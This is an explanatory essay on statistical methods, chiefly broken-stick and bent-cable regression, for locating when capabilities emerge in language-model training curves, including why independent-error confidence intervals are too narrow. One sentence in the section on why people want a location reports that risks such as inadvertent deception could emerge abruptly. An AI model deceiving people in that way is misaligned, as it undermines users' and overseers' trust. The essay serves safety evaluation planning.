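# Bent cable regression for locating when capabilities emerge, and why confidence intervals that assume independent errors mislead

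## Scaling curves and the claim that a capability emerges

Bent cable regression estimates where a trend changes slope. It fits two straight lines joined by a smooth bend, so it suits changes that may have been gradual. Most of the statistical work on it comes from ecology, physiology and climate research. Applied to language models, it could estimate the point in training, or the model size, at which a flat test score begins to rise, which people often judge by eye. The standard formulas for the estimate's margin of error assume that the errors in the data are independent. Successive scores from a single training run violate that assumption, and the resulting margins are usually too narrow.

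### Checkpoints, benchmarks and chance

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, in many small steps over billions or trillions of tokens. During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Anyone with a checkpoint can run the model as it was when the copy was saved. *ZGCM-1* (2026), the technical report on an open model for mathematics and search tasks, gives test scores for 54 checkpoints of one model, the first after 0.04 trillion tokens and the last after 4.19 trillion.

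Those tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a fixed scoring rule. One of the most used, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, with four options each. Guessing gets about 25% of them right, which is the benchmark's chance level. Where the number of options varies, chance is the average across questions of one divided by the number of options. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) calculates 25.04% this way for a set of 3,842 questions. When the model has to write out the answer, such as the sum of two three-digit numbers, chance is close to zero.

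To compare benchmarks with different chance levels, Su, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves During Pretraining?*, rescaled accuracy:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{norm} = \frac{\mathrm{acc}_{raw} - \mathrm{chance}}{1 - \mathrm{chance}}$$

Guessing now scores 0 and answering every question correctly scores 1, so a raw 55% on a four-option benchmark becomes 0.40. But a score slightly above chance is weaker evidence of ability than it looks. Always picking the option that was most often correct in the training data, without reading the question, scores 28.09% on the medical questions.

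### Two kinds of scaling curve

A scaling curve plots a benchmark score against training tokens, compute, model size or pretraining loss (the model's average error at predicting text). The term covers two rather different kinds of plot.

One kind of scaling curve follows a single model through its training, checkpoint by checkpoint. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports such a curve for a model trained on about 2.5 trillion tokens. Its MMLU accuracy was near 25% at the early checkpoints and about 55% at the end. The developers divided training into three phases, and at the start of each they changed the mix of data and the schedule for the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment of the weights is. If the slope of the curve changed near 0.6 trillion tokens, where the second phase began, those changes could be the cause.

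The other plot takes one final score from each of several models, trained separately and usually at different sizes. It has far fewer points, because each one requires a whole training run. It shows how large a model must be, or how much compute its training must use, before the score rises, whereas a checkpoint curve shows only when the score rose for one particular model. The points also differ statistically, because each checkpoint in a run is trained from the one before it, while separately trained models may share a recipe and a data source but are not trained from one another.

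### What "emergence" meant in 2022

The claim that capabilities emerge became prominent through scaling curves that compare separately trained models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They argued that nobody could therefore have predicted the ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a scaling curve, performance is "near-random until a certain critical threshold of scale is reached", and then climbs well above chance.

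One of their examples was an arithmetic test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, until the score jumped at $2 \cdot 10^{22}$ floating-point operations, in a model with 13 billion parameters (weights). In Google's LaMDA family, the jump came at $10^{23}$ operations and 68 billion parameters, which is five times as much compute. On MMLU, models trained with about $10^{22}$ operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to $5 \cdot 10^{23}$ were clearly above chance.

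Wei and colleagues also list a single emergence scale for each ability in a table. For Word in Context, a benchmark on the meanings of words in sentences, the figure is $2.5 \cdot 10^{24}$ operations, the training compute of Google's largest PaLM model. The next smaller PaLM they discuss used about $3 \cdot 10^{23}$ and did not beat chance. If there is a threshold for this family, it could lie anywhere between these two values, a roughly eightfold range, and the published figure is the top of that range. The table has no margins of error. Wei and colleagues also did not consider the scale a fixed property of the ability, since on 14 tasks a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while the larger GPT-3 (175 billion) and LaMDA (137 billion) did not.

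Researchers have since applied the term to training time as well as model size. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) took about 20 checkpoints from each of nine models and recorded, for 91 simple tasks, the first checkpoint at which accuracy passed a fixed level. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) used small models of five sizes, with ten training runs per size, each from different random starting weights. It found that the same capability can appear abruptly at different moments in different runs.

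In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) identified sharpness and unpredictability as two defining marks of emergence in the earlier literature, and argued that both depend heavily on the researcher's choice of metric. The two properties are separate, since a sharp change can occur at a predictable point and a gradual one can be unexpected.

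### Why people want a location

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the computing cost of a frontier training run at about $500 million. During a run, developers mostly watch the loss and test the model on benchmarks at intervals, as Liu and colleagues describe. They can forecast the course of the loss before training starts. But abrupt transitions break this kind of extrapolation for individual capabilities, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models.

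Developers also choose training data and methods for a large model by trying them on small ones. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) examined this practice on 30 benchmarks. A benchmark is of little use for that choice if every small model is still guessing on it. A developer who knew roughly where the score starts to rise would know how large the trial models need to be.

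Wei and colleagues pointed out that safety risks could emerge in the same way as abilities, such as inadvertent deception and the synthesis of harmful content. The *International AI Safety Report* describes sudden jumps as a planning problem, because it is hard to anticipate when AI systems will acquire strategically relevant abilities. Companies and regulators have built procedures to deal with this. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines critical capability levels, at which a model without further safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google tests various checkpoints and versions of its models, and sets "alert thresholds" meant to warn if a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

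The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), part of the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, covers only the most advanced of these models. It asks their providers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached so far. The estimate can be a range of time or a probability distribution, and providers must state their assumptions and uncertainties. They also choose trigger points for lighter tests during development, such as set amounts of training compute.

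Locating a bend in a benchmark curve would help in setting Google's alert thresholds and in making the European date estimates, although neither document requires it. Google's thresholds may draw on expert judgement as well as test results. The margin of error on the bend's location would matter as much as the estimate itself. A developer who believes that a dangerous skill appears between 2.0 and 2.1 trillion tokens, when the data only support a range from 1.5 to 2.6 trillion, could schedule the test too late.

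### Errors, intervals and independence

Regression treats each observation as a point on a curve plus an error:

$$y_i = f(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

For a checkpoint curve, $x_i$ is the number of training tokens at checkpoint $i$, $y_i$ is the benchmark score there, and $f$ gives the expected average score at that stage of training. The error $\varepsilon_i$ is the difference between the actual score and that average, and it doesn't necessarily come from a mistake. Heineman and colleagues found that over the last 30 checkpoints in the training of models with a billion parameters, accuracy on ARC Challenge, a science benchmark, varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points.

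The curve $f$ has parameters, such as the slope of a line or the place where the slope changes. Fitting the curve means choosing the parameter values that bring it closest to the data, usually by minimizing the sum of squared errors. Another set of data would have given somewhat different values. The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if the whole study were repeated many times. In simple cases, a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

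A benchmark score is the easiest case to work through. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 3,842 questions and $p$ near one half, the standard error is 0.8 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about ±1.6 points, the figure that *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* reports. Three of the benchmarks in *ZGCM-1* have only 50 questions each, so one question moves the score by two points, and the same formula gives a margin of about ±14 points.

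The 95% is the coverage the method is supposed to have, meaning the share of repetitions in which an interval built by the method contains the true value. Any single interval either contains the true value or does not. If the intervals from a 95% method contain the true value in only 60% of repetitions, they are too narrow, even if the arithmetic is correct.

Checking an interval's coverage takes many repetitions with a known answer, which are rare in AI research. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, did this on a small scale by training 30 tiny models on an artificial language, changing only the random seed between runs. The models learned to continue a sequence that had already occurred in the text, and this skill appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. Howe used 15 runs to set the width of a forecast interval for when the skill would emerge, aiming for 90% coverage,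 and found that the other 15 runs all fell inside their intervals. This result is encouraging but doesn't measure coverage precisely, because a method with a true coverage of only 82% would still get 15 out of 15 about one time in twenty.

The meaning of a confidence interval also depends on which part of a study one imagines repeating. Su and colleagues compared two groups of benchmark questions in 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and found an average gap of 7.3 points, with a 95% interval from 5.5 to 9.2. They note that this interval reflects variation between the combinations. It doesn't cover how the results would vary if someone trained the same models again, because each model had been trained only once.

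The formulas above also assume that the errors are independent, meaning that knowing one of them is no help in guessing another. Suppose someone wants to estimate the average temperature at noon on the first of July in some town. Thirty readings from thirty different years are close to independent, because a hot first of July in one year is little help in predicting the next. If the same person instead takes a reading every second for one hour on a single first of July, a formula that treats the 3,600 readings as independent will return a tiny standard error. But that hour may have fallen in a heatwave, ten degrees above normal, so that every reading is too high by about the same amount. More readings from that hour would narrow the confidence interval further without moving it closer to the true average.

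Errors in the scores of successive checkpoints from one run may be correlated, since each checkpoint starts from the weights of the one before. Anyone who wants to say where a capability emerged on a checkpoint curve therefore has to determine whether the slope changes abruptly or gradually, and whether these scores can support a confidence interval for the location of that change.

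## What "the point where a capability emerges" can mean

A confidence interval for the point where a capability emerges requires a definition of that point. Researchers use at least five rules to locate it, and on the same curve these rules can give points a trillion tokens apart. The location also depends on how the benchmark awards credit and which quantity is on the horizontal axis.

### Five rules and one curve

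As before, $f(x)$ is the expected score after $x$ training tokens. The rules are:

- The corner of a broken stick. Fit $b_0 + b_1 x + b_2 \max(0, x - c)$ to the scores, which gives two straight lines that meet at $c$. The best-fitting $c$ is the emergence point.
- The onset of a bend. Fit two straight lines joined by a quadratic arc that is centred at $\tau$ and has half-width $\gamma$. The emergence point is $\tau - \gamma$, where the slope starts to change.
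- The steepest slope, which is the $x$ at which $f'(x)$ is largest.
- The first crossing of a fixed level $\theta$, which is the smallest $x$ with $f(x) \geq \theta$.
- A fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the model's final or best score, which is the smallest $x$ with $f(x) \geq \alpha f_{final}$.

To see how far apart they can be, take an S-shaped curve without any noise, with $x$ in trillions of tokens:

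$$f(x) = \frac{0.8}{1 + e^{-(x-2)/0.2}}$$

The score is close to zero at first, passes 40% at 2 trillion tokens and levels off at 80%.

| Rule | Emergence point (trillion tokens) | Score at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Onset of a bend | 1.18 | 1.3% |
| Corner of a broken stick | 1.43 | 4.4% |
| First corner of a three-line fit | 1.48 | 5.5% |
| First crossing of 20% | 1.78 | 20% |
| Steepest slope | 2.00 | 40% |
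| Half of the final score | 2.00 | 40% |
| First crossing of 50% | 2.10 | 50% |
| 80% of the final score | 2.28 | 64% |
| First crossing of 80% | never | – |

The bend and the broken stick are least-squares fits to the part of the curve before 2 trillion tokens, with the first line held at zero. The three-line fit uses the whole curve up to 4 trillion tokens, with the outer lines held flat at 0% and 80%.

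The earliest and latest estimates of the emergence point are 1.1 trillion tokens apart, and more data would not bring them closer because the curve has no noise. The point where the slope is steepest and the point where the score reaches half its final value coincide only because this curve is symmetrical. The corner's location also depends on how much of the curve the fit includes, so the corner appears twice.

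The first two rules, onset and corner, locate a feature of the best-fitting approximation to the curve, while a crossing is a property of the curve itself. This curve rises from the very beginning, if only by tiny amounts, so it has no later point at which it starts to rise. The fitted model has such a point because its arc has to begin somewhere.

Noise tends to make the first crossing of a level come too early, because one lucky checkpoint is enough. Suppose the expected score stays at 47% for ten checkpoints, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 2 points. The chance that at least one of the ten scores exceeds 50% is about one half. Reading the crossing off a fitted logistic curve avoids this problem, and resampling the test questions then gives a confidence interval for the crossing. The steepest slope is even harder to find. With checkpoints every 20 billion tokens,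 the example curve gains at most 2 points from one checkpoint to the next, while the noise in each difference has a standard deviation of 2.8 points.

### How recent studies choose

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) uses the corner. Attention heads are the parts of a model that determine which earlier tokens it draws on when it predicts the next one. An induction head continues repeated sequences. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head makes B more likely. To detect these heads, the researchers gave models a random sequence of up to 50 tokens twice in a row. They then measured how strongly each head attended from a token in the second copy to the token that came after it in the first copy.

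This score stays low early in training, rises abruptly and then levels off, so Aoyama and colleagues fitted three connected straight lines to each curve. They took the first knot, where the flat line meets the rising one, as the emergence point. They also mention two other rules from earlier work, which pick the point where the slope is steepest or the first point above a given level.

With one emergence point for each of 35 models, they looked for a law that would predict it from the training set-up. The models differed in batch size $B$ (the number of sequences per update of the weights) and context size $C$ (the number of tokens per sequence). A regression on the logarithms gave the number of updates $U$ at which induction heads emerge:

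$$U = \frac{e^{13.263}}{B^{0.369}\, C^{0.616}}$$

Model size made no significant difference across models from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Multiplying the number of updates $U$ by $BC$ gives the number of tokens, and the predicted and observed numbers correlate at r = .986.

Because the emergence points range over more than an order of magnitude, that correlation can be close to 1 even if many individual predictions are well off. Predicting models left out of the fit is a stricter test. When Aoyama and colleagues left out a fifth of the models at a time, the law explained between 77% and 93% of the variance.

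Each of these emergence points came from a single training run. The researchers trained six of the configurations with two more seeds and found standard deviations between 0.008 and 0.064. The tabulated values appear, from their size, to be base-10 logarithms of the number of updates. If so, the spread between seeds is about 2% to 16%, and the law's prediction differs from the three-seed average by roughly 35% in two of the six configurations. The knot is therefore fairly reproducible across seeds, and the law predicts its order of magnitude well.

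The checkpoints also limit how precisely a knot can be located. The researchers saved one every 10 million tokens between 10 and 100 million, and one every 100 million after that. With a batch size of 128 and a context size of 1,024, the heads emerged at around 127 million tokens. The nearest checkpoints were at 100 and 200 million, so the knot's exact position between them depends on the fitted lines. For some public models, the checkpoints start too late to locate the knot at all. The earliest OLMo checkpoint was saved after 4 billion tokens, by which time the transition was probably over.

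Rules based on a level need no fitted curve. Liu and colleagues preferred them because many of their curves were noisy or irregular, and because they cared more about the order in which tasks emerge than the sharpness of each rise. They compared absolute thresholds (a fixed accuracy) with relative ones (a fixed fraction of the model's best accuracy on the task), using rank correlations between models. A correlation of 1 means that two models acquired the tasks in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. Over 36 pairs of models, the mean correlation was .860 for an absolute threshold of 50% and .528 for a relative threshold of 50%. One pair of models had a correlation of .085 under the relative threshold. With stricter thresholds, the mean was .790 for 80% accuracy sustained over three successive checkpoints and .500 for 80% of the best accuracy.

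Whether models learn skills in a common order depends a good deal on what counts as having learned one. Liu and colleagues suggest that relative thresholds too easily count weak models as having learned a skill. A model whose best accuracy on a task is 6% reaches half its best score at 3%, and we learn little about the skill from when that happens. This seems right to me, but the absolute rule has its own advantage in this comparison.

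Tasks that never reached the level went into a single group at the end of the ranking, so two models that fail the same tasks automatically agree on that part of the ranking.

### When the metric creates the jump

Many benchmarks give credit only for a completely correct answer. If an answer has $k$ tokens and the model gets each of them right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the exact-match score is $p^k$. For ten tokens, a per-token accuracy of .5 gives an exact-match score of about .001, while .8 gives .11 and .9 gives .35.

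Suppose that per-token accuracy rises in a straight line, from 50% at 1 trillion tokens to 90% at 3 trillion. At intervals of half a trillion tokens, the exact-match scores are 0.1%, 0.6%, 2.8%, 10.7% and 34.9%. A plot of these scores seems to turn upwards at around 2 trillion tokens, although per-token accuracy rises at the same rate throughout.

Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the jumps to researchers scoring smoothly improving models with discontinuous or strongly nonlinear metrics. When they rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic with token edit distance, which gives partial credit for nearly correct answers, they found steady improvement instead of a jump. They added that small tests make the problem worse. A model with a 0.1% chance of answering each question correctly will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten, and so appear to lack the ability entirely.

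The choice of metric can also move the emergence point a long way. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (Alpay and Alakkad, 2026) works through a case in which a model of size $\lambda$ is right with probability $1 - 1/\lambda$. This probability rises from .889 at size 9 to .9 at size 10, so a pass mark of .9 turns a gain of about one percentage point into a jump from fail to pass. If the task instead requires ten independent parts to be right, each with this probability, the model reaches .9 only at about size 95. In real answers, a model that gets the first digits of a sum right is more likely to get the others right too, so the exact-match score is higher than the $p^k$ expected under independence.

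But although a metric can create a jump, it may not have created every one. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) first object to token edit distance. If the correct sum is 21, the answers 22 and 11 get the same partial credit because each has one digit off by one, although 22 is much closer. A metric that ignores the structure of a task may rise smoothly without measuring progress on it.

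Their other reply is an experiment in which they trained small models on an artificial language with a grammar and rules about which words can go together. At around 1,000 training iterations, the share of generated sentences in which subject, verb and object fitted together rose from almost zero to almost 100%. The training loss, a continuous measure, dropped at the same point. When the models had to put scrambled sentences back in order, metrics that gave partial credit also jumped. The experiment refutes the general claim that jumps disappear under a continuous metric, but it can't show how many of the jumps in large models are real, because it used tiny models and an invented language.

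Lubana and colleagues also tested how the transition moves when the language becomes harder. They varied the number of descriptive properties, words such as "tall" that the model has to match with suitable nouns, from 14,800 to 38,800. Their theory treats learning as percolation, in which random links between points suddenly join most of them into one large cluster. It predicts that the time to the transition grows in proportion to the square root of the number of properties. To check this, they divided the training iterations by various powers of that number and looked for the power that made the curves line up. This method can show how a transition shifts between settings, but it doesn't give a confidence interval for the transition in any one run.

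In the unscrambling task, the power that worked best was 0.5 for metrics based on how highly the model ranked suitable words, 1.5 for accuracy and 2 for the log-likelihood of the correct sentence. Doubling the number of properties would therefore delay the transition for the same models by a factor of 1.4, 2.8 or 4, depending on the metric.

The estimates in the induction-head study have a similar spread. Aoyama and colleagues repeated their regression with other measures, including whether the model predicts B after the second A. For a batch size of 16 and a context size of 1,024, the fitted equations put emergence at about 2,900 updates when measured by the head's attention, 3,400 by the average rank of the correct token among the model's predictions, and 9,200 by accuracy. Accuracy gives the latest estimate because it counts only cases where the correct token ranks first. The token can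 rise from rank 50,257, the lowest in the vocabulary, to rank 2 without raising accuracy.

### Tokens, updates or loss

A rise in score can look abrupt or gradual depending on whether the token axis is linear or logarithmic. In a run of 4 trillion tokens, a climb between 10 and 100 billion tokens takes up 28% of a logarithmic axis that starts at 1 billion, so it looks gradual. It takes up about 2% of a linear axis, so it looks like a step. A climb between 1.5 and 2.5 trillion tokens looks more abrupt on the logarithmic axis, where it takes up 6% of the width, than on the linear axis, where it takes up 25%.

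Stretching the axis doesn't move level crossings. If the score first reaches 50%, or a given fraction of its final value, at a certain checkpoint, it does so on any axis that keeps the checkpoints in the same order. The other three rules depend on slopes, which change when the axis is stretched. In the example curve, the steepest point moves from 2.00 to 2.04 trillion tokens on a logarithmic axis. Corners and bends can move further, because a straight line in tokens is a curve in log tokens, which changes the best fit.

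Changing the unit from updates to tokens can even reverse a conclusion about whether a capability emerges earlier or later. Under the law of Aoyama and colleagues, raising the batch size from 16 to 128 at a context size of 1,024 makes induction heads emerge earlier in updates, at 1,340 instead of about 2,900. But each update now processes eight times as many tokens, so the heads emerge later in tokens, at 176 million instead of 47 million.

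Du, Zeng, Dong and Tang (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plot performance against pretraining loss instead. They found that on some tasks models do no better than guessing until their loss falls below a certain value, and that this holds for continuous metrics too. Using loss puts small models trained for a long time and large models trained briefly on a common scale. However, the loss depends on the text used to measure it and on how the model divides text into tokens, so a threshold from one family of models may not apply to another.

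A threshold in loss is also hard to convert into a point in training. Loss falls more and more slowly, so a narrow interval in loss can correspond to a wide interval in tokens. Suppose the loss after $x$ trillion tokens is $1.7 + 0.6x^{-0.3}$, an invented but typical shape. An uncertainty of ±0.01 in the loss threshold then corresponds to about ±0.06 trillion tokens if the model reaches the threshold after 1 trillion tokens, and about ±0.23 trillion if it reaches it after 3 trillion.

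### What an interval would have to refer to

Two groups could study the run behind the example curve and publish 95% intervals of 1.1 to 1.3 and 2.2 to 2.4 trillion tokens. Both could be right, because the first interval contains the start of the bend and the second contains the point where the model reaches 80% of its final score. The true value is undefined until researchers choose the metric, the axis and the rule for picking the point on the curve. They also have to say whether the curve shows one run or an average over many. If some runs acquire a skill and others never do, the average can cross a given score at a point where no single run crosses it.

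The choice of rule should depend on the purpose. A developer who wants to start testing for a dangerous skill before a model is any good at it needs the onset, or the point where the score crosses a very low level. If a safety policy requires safeguards once a model solves half of a set of tasks, the relevant point is where the score crosses 50%, and the shape of the curve before that matters only for forecasting the crossing. Corners and bends are the right target for finding where the trend changed.

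## An abrupt break: the broken stick model

The simplest way to describe a change of trend is to assume that it happened at a single point. If the score itself changes suddenly there, say from 25% just before 100 billion tokens to 35% just after, the break is a jump. If the score is continuous and only its slope changes, the break is a kink. The broken stick describes a kink. With its corner at $\tau$, the formula from the list of rules becomes

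$$f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + \beta_2 \max(0,\, x - \tau)$$

The slope is $\beta_1$ before $\tau$ and $\beta_1 + \beta_2$ after it, so $\beta_2$ is the change in slope. Researchers in many fields use this model. *Robust bent line regression* (Zhang and Li, 2016) gives the example of gravel-bed rivers, which carry a fairly steady amount of sediment at low flow and far more once the flow passes a threshold.

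### Fitting by trial

The only difficult parameter is $\tau$. For any fixed value of it, $\max(0, x_i - \tau)$ is just a known number for each checkpoint, and ordinary least squares gives the best $\beta_0$, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ directly. That suggests a simple procedure:

1. Choose a value of $\tau$.
2. Calculate $\max(0, x_i - \tau)$ for every checkpoint and solve for the three coefficients.
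3. Record the sum of squared errors.
4. Repeat this over a fine grid of values and keep the $\tau$ with the smallest sum.

Suppose a training run has 40 checkpoints between 10 billion and 1 trillion tokens, evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis. The variable $x$ is the base-10 logarithm of the number of tokens, so one unit of $x$ is a tenfold increase, or decade. The expected score stays at a chance level of 25% until 100 billion tokens, then rises by 20 points per decade, reaching 45% at the end. The errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, about what the sampling of questions alone would produce near chance on a benchmark of 1,900 questions.

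A grid from 20 to 500 billion tokens in steps of 0.01 decades requires about 140 regressions, which a computer runs in a fraction of a second. Excluding the two ends of the range keeps at least six checkpoints on each side of the corner, enough to fit a line.

Zhang and Li adapted a quicker method from earlier work. It starts from a guess for $\tau$ and fits two lines that don't have to meet there. The gap between the lines at the guess, divided by the difference between their slopes, gives the distance to the point where they cross. That point becomes the next guess, and the procedure repeats until the gap closes. Zhang and Li also replaced squared errors with a measure based on the ranks of the errors, because a few outliers can shift a least-squares fit substantially. In their data on the running speed of mammals, the outliers were very slow animals such as sloths. A few faulty evaluations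 could shift the fit to a scaling curve in the same way.

### The margin of error

The gap between the two lines also gives a standard error for $\tau$. Suppose the break is in the middle of the range, so that each line has $n/2$ evenly spaced points. A fitted line is most precise at the centre of its points, where its standard error is $\sigma/\sqrt{n/2}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors. The standard error is twice as large at either end, so each line has a variance of $8\sigma^2/n$ at the break.

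The two lines depend on different checkpoints, so if the errors are independent, the variances add up. The gap between the lines at the corner then has a variance of $16\sigma^2/n$ and a standard error of $4\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Where the slopes differ by $\beta_2$, an error of one point in the gap moves the crossing by $1/|\beta_2|$, which gives

$$SE(\hat\tau) = \frac{4\sigma}{|\beta_2|\sqrt{n}}$$

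Unlike the broken stick model, this calculation does not require the two lines to meet. The result is the same in large samples, because $\tau$ can move to where the lines cross.

In the example, the standard error of the gap is 0.63 points. Dividing by 20 points per decade gives a standard error of 0.032 decades for $\tau$, so the 95% interval extends 0.062 decades on either side of the estimate. If the estimate is 100 billion tokens, the interval runs from about 87 to 115 billion.

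If the break were a quarter of the way along the range, the standard error would be 15% larger. A researcher who is sure that the model is guessing before the break can fix the first line at 25%. Only the second line is then uncertain, which narrows the interval to 90 to 111 billion tokens.

An interval of 87 to 115 billion is narrow for these data. Only two of the 40 checkpoints lie inside it, and the rise in their scores is too small to see, since even at the upper end the expected score is 1.2 points above chance, barely more than the standard deviation of a single error. The precision comes almost entirely from fitting two straight lines to the other 38 checkpoints and extending them until they meet, so it depends on the curve being straight right up to the corner. It also depends on the errors being independent, since correlated checkpoints provide less information than $\sqrt{n}$ implies.

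### Why jumps are easier to locate

With four times as many checkpoints, the standard error of a kink's location would be half as large. The error in a jump's location shrinks faster. Grønneberg, Hermansen and Hjort (2014), in *Estimation, Inference and Model Selection for Jump Regression Models*, show that it shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so four times as many observations reduce it to a quarter.

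A misplaced jump puts every observation between the true and estimated locations on the wrong level, off by the full height of the jump, so a few such observations are enough to reveal the mistake. A small shift in a kink, however, changes the curve very little, and almost not at all near the corner.

Suppose the score in the example jumped by only 4 points at 100 billion tokens and was flat on both sides. Least squares would place the jump between the correct pair of checkpoints, at 94 and 106 billion tokens, about 95% of the time. This range is narrower than the kink's interval, even though the score rises by 20 points in total after the kink.

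Every jump location between two neighbouring checkpoints gives the same sum of squared errors. The data cannot narrow the location further, so Grønneberg and colleagues take the midpoint. They also found that the error in a jump's estimated location does not follow a normal distribution, even in large samples. A confidence interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is therefore wrong for a jump, and they suggest simulating the correct distribution instead.

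### Where the usual theory fails

For a kink, the normal distribution does apply, but standard proofs don't cover this case because they require the sum of squared errors to be smooth in all the parameters. As $\tau$ moves past a checkpoint, that checkpoint switches from the second line to the first, and the derivative of the sum with respect to $\tau$ jumps. Feder (1975), in *On Asymptotic Distribution Theory in Segmented Regression Problems*, converted the problem into one smooth enough for the classical methods and showed that the results carry over to the original. Hinkley (1969), in *Problems Associated with Points of Discontinuity*, had derived the large-sample distribution of an estimated change point for a different model, a sequence of observations whose distribution changes at an unknown moment.

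The standard error formula also assumes that a break exists. If $\beta_2$ is zero, $\tau$ has no effect on the curve, so every value of $\tau$ fits equally well. In a companion paper, *The Log Likelihood Ratio in Segmented Regression*, Feder (1975) gave examples in which the model has more segments than the true curve. In these examples, the estimates were not normally distributed even in large samples, and the usual test statistic did not follow its chi-squared distribution. In *Testing a Nonlinear Regression Specification*, Gallant (1977) described the same failure for nonlinear terms in general and added that the standard iterative fitting methods tend to work badly when the term isn't needed.

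Choosing $\tau$ by grid search leads to more false alarms. If a researcher fixes $\tau$ before looking at the data, a 5% test of whether $\beta_2$ is zero will find a break in a straight line 5% of the time. A grid search picks the $\tau$ at which the break looks strongest, so if it covers the middle 80% of the range, the same test will find such a break about 20% of the time, even with independent errors.

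A sup-F test avoids this. It calculates the usual F statistic for every $\tau$ on the grid, takes the largest, and compares it with the distribution of the largest value when there is no break. Zhang and Li's test uses the same principle and only requires fitting one straight line. Piepho and Ogutu (2003), in *Inference for the break point in segmented regression*, derived a test from earlier results on parameters that drop out of the model when the null hypothesis is true. They could also construct a confidence interval for the break point if they had replicate data. For a language model, replicates would be further training runs with the same recipe.

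None of this matters much in the 40-checkpoint example, where the change of slope is about 18 standard errors from zero. If the score rose by only 2 points per decade, the change of slope would be less than two standard errors from zero. The formula would give an interval from 24 to 417 billion tokens, but even that width would be unreliable, because the estimated corner could land almost anywhere on the grid.

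### The corner of a smooth curve

A test for a break compares the broken stick with a straight line. If the test rejects the straight line, the true curve may have a corner, or it may just be curved. Chiu, Lockhart and Routledge (2006), in *Bent-Cable Regression Theory and Applications*, observed that researchers are often tempted to conclude from a broken-stick fit that a change was abrupt, even when little theory supports it. The fit can't provide evidence that the change was abrupt, because the model has a corner whatever the data look like. The paper treats the broken stick as a special case of the bent cable.

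The broken stick fit can mislead badly when the true curve has no corner. If that curve is a quadratic and the observations are evenly spaced, the fit puts a corner at the midpoint of the sampled range, so shifting the range moves the corner.

To prove this, rescale the range so that it runs from 0 to 1. A broken stick can absorb any straight line, so only the squared term of the quadratic, $cx^2$, affects where the corner goes. After subtracting its best-fitting straight line, $c(x^2 - x + \tfrac{1}{6})$ remains, with a mean square of $c^2/180$. Now add a corner at $t$, and let $r_t(x)$ be what remains of $\max(0, x-t)$ after subtracting its own best-fitting line. By the standard least-squares formula, the corner reduces the mean squared error by

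$$\frac{\left(\int_0^1 r_t(x)\, c\,(x^2 - x + \tfrac{1}{6})\,dx\right)^2}{\int_0^1 r_t(x)^2\,dx} = \frac{\left(c\,t^2(1-t)^2/12\right)^2}{t^3(1-t)^3/3} = \frac{c^2\,t(1-t)}{48}$$

Since $t(1-t)$ is largest at $t = \tfrac{1}{2}$, the best corner is at the midpoint. The reduction there is $c^2/192$, which is 15/16 of the $c^2/180$ that the straight line left unexplained. So the broken stick also fits the quadratic well enough that a plot of the two would not look wrong.

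A broken stick fitted to a quadratic curve between 1 billion and 100 billion tokens on a logarithmic axis will have its break at the midpoint, 10 billion tokens. If the run continues along the same curve to 1 trillion tokens, the break moves to about 32 billion, although the curve over the first 100 billion tokens has not changed.

The confidence interval can be narrow even when the curve has no corner. Suppose the score in the 40-checkpoint example followed a quadratic in log tokens, from 25% at 10 billion tokens to 45% at 1 trillion, with the same errors. The best-fitting corner would again be at 100 billion tokens, with a slope change of 10 points per decade. The poor fit near the corner and the ends would raise the standard deviation of the residuals only from 1 to 1.07 points, and the formula would return an interval from 74 to 136 billion tokens. A quick check is to refit without the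 last third of the checkpoints. A real corner should stay roughly where it was, but one that only marks the midpoint of a smooth curve will move.

### Emergence as an elbow

Broken sticks have already entered the study of emergence. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, defined the point of emergence as the corner $E$ in

$$\mathrm{Perf} = A \cdot \max(E - L,\, 0) + B$$

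where $L$ is the pretraining loss. This is a broken stick whose first line is flat at $B$. The sign inside the brackets is reversed because a lower loss means a better model. Snell and colleagues knew that earlier work had modelled performance well with a smooth exponential function of the loss. They chose the corner because it marks a precise point at which emergence begins. That is a reasonable way to define a target for prediction, but it means that $E$ may owe part of its location to the range of losses in the data.

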